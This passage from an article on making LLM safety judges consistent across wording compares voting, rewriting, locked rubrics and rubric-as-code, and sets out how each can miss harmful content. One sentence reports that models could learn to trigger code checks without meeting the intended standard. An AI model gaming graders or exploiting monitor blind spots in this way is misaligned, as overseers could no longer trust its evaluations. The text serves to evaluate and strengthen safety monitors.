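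The developer could instead flag a response if any of the five wordings flags it. The miss rate is then no higher than the lowest miss rate among the five, but the false alarm rate could be as high as the sum of their false alarm rates.

This certificate does not cover a customer who writes her own policy, because her wording is outside the fixed set. If the system generates five variants of her policy, the variants depend on her phrasing, so the invariance is lost. The vote also does not protect against changes in the wording of the content.

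### Rewriting inputs into a standard form

Another option is to put a rewriter in front of the judge to turn every input into a standard form, which is all the judge reads. Two phrasings that produce the same standard form must then get the same verdict, apart from random variation between runs. If the rewriter produces identical text for 95 of 100 pairs of paraphrases, at most five pairs can get different verdicts because of their wording.

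Simple code can remove extra spaces or standardise quotation marks, and a developer can prove what it does. Recognising that two differently worded requests mean the same thing takes a language model, whose output may also depend on the wording. If such a model rewrites requests before they reach the judge, the sensitivity may move from the judge to the rewriter. A certificate for the whole system has to include the rewriter's version and prompt, and the test has to start from the original texts, not the rewritten ones.

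The rewriter can also lose the detail that makes a text harmful. If it reduced "Don't let anyone in." and "Prevent any unauthorized access." to the same sentence, the verdicts would match, but one could easily be wrong. It might refuse to rewrite a dangerous request, and the judge would then approve the refusal. These risks are easier to control for a policy, which people can rewrite and check once, than for millions of user messages.

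### Locking a rubric

*RULERS* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to rubrics for grading essays and summaries. A language model first compiles the written rubric into a checklist and a set of rules for what evidence the judge must quote. The system stores a hash of the result, a short fingerprint that reveals any later change. For each text, the judge answers every checklist item with 0, 1 or 2, a program checks that the quotations appear in the text, and another step converts the answers into a score calibrated to human grades.

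The experiment used each rubric in its original form, with the score levels in reverse order, and paraphrased. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, reversing the order hardly changed the locked system's agreement with human graders, but it sharply lowered an ordinary judge's agreement on one set of essays. Agreement is averaged over many texts, so it could hide changes in the scores of individual texts.

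Locking also adds little to the system's accuracy. On those essays, agreement was 0.73 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It fell to 0.70 without locking and to 0.26 without calibration.

The compiler's output also varies. When Hong and colleagues had GPT-4o compile the same rubric three times, nearly every item was faithful to the source, but the checklists differed. For the summary rubric, the number of items requiring a quotation from a single sentence averaged 11.7 out of 20, with a standard deviation of 7.2. Locking keeps one checklist and discards the others, so a bound on the result covers only that checklist. Anyone who rewords the rubric and compiles it again needs a new test.

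*ExecRubrics* (Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein, 2026) goes further and compiles the rubric into Python code, which scores answers without a language model and always gives the same text the same score. But the choice of model that writes the code matters even more. On HealthBench, the benchmark with criteria written by clinicians, code by GPT-5.5 picked the better answer in 53% of pairs, code by Gemini 3.5 Flash in 48% and code by Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40%. GPT-5.5 reached 64% when it judged the answers directly. Code did much better on a benchmark of argument quality, where the best version matched direct judging.

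The wording of the content affects both systems. Code that looks for particular words may be more sensitive to wording than a language model is, and Dhole and colleagues warn that models could learn to trigger the checks without meeting the intended standard.

### Costs, lost detection and stable mistakes

| Approach | Cost | How detection can suffer |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency training | One round of training, nothing extra per verdict | The model drifts towards "safe" or loses accuracy |
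| Vote over five wordings | Five calls, or about two to three with selective aggregation | The vote keeps nearly all shared misses |
| Standard-form rewriter | An extra model call for each item | The rewriter drops or refuses the harmful part |
| Locked checklist | 2.2 to 3.8 times the tokens of direct scoring | The judge can't quote evidence of an omission |
| Rubric as code | Up to 192 times faster than a 30-billion-parameter judge | The code misses harm that it has no rule for |

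The omission problem matters for safety because the dangerous error in the hypothetical surgery system was a missing note about bleomycin, and no quotation from the assessment could reveal its absence. Even when a quotation exists, a program can check only that it appears in the text. *SoK* (2026), on grading legal exams, separates that check from whether the passage means what the judge claims and whether it justifies the points.

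None of these methods corrects an inaccurate judge. Flips fell by 81% for the smaller ShieldGemma, the largest drop among the six guards, but its accuracy on BeaverTails after training was 49%, about chance. Paraphrase-conformal calibration achieved its guarantee by giving up most of its detection. Judges can also agree on a flawed reading of a rubric (*PReMISE*, 2026).

Locking also requires choosing a wording, and that choice can change the miss rate. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026), judges consistently rated more responses harmful when the prompt called them a "seasoned content safety specialist" than when it called them a "senior AI safety evaluator". The study had no correct labels to compare against, so it can't show which prompt was more accurate. A developer could lock either one and get equally stable verdicts. To choose between them,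 she needs test cases whose correct verdicts she already knows. *SoK* would require any judge and rubric to pass such cases before grading real answers.
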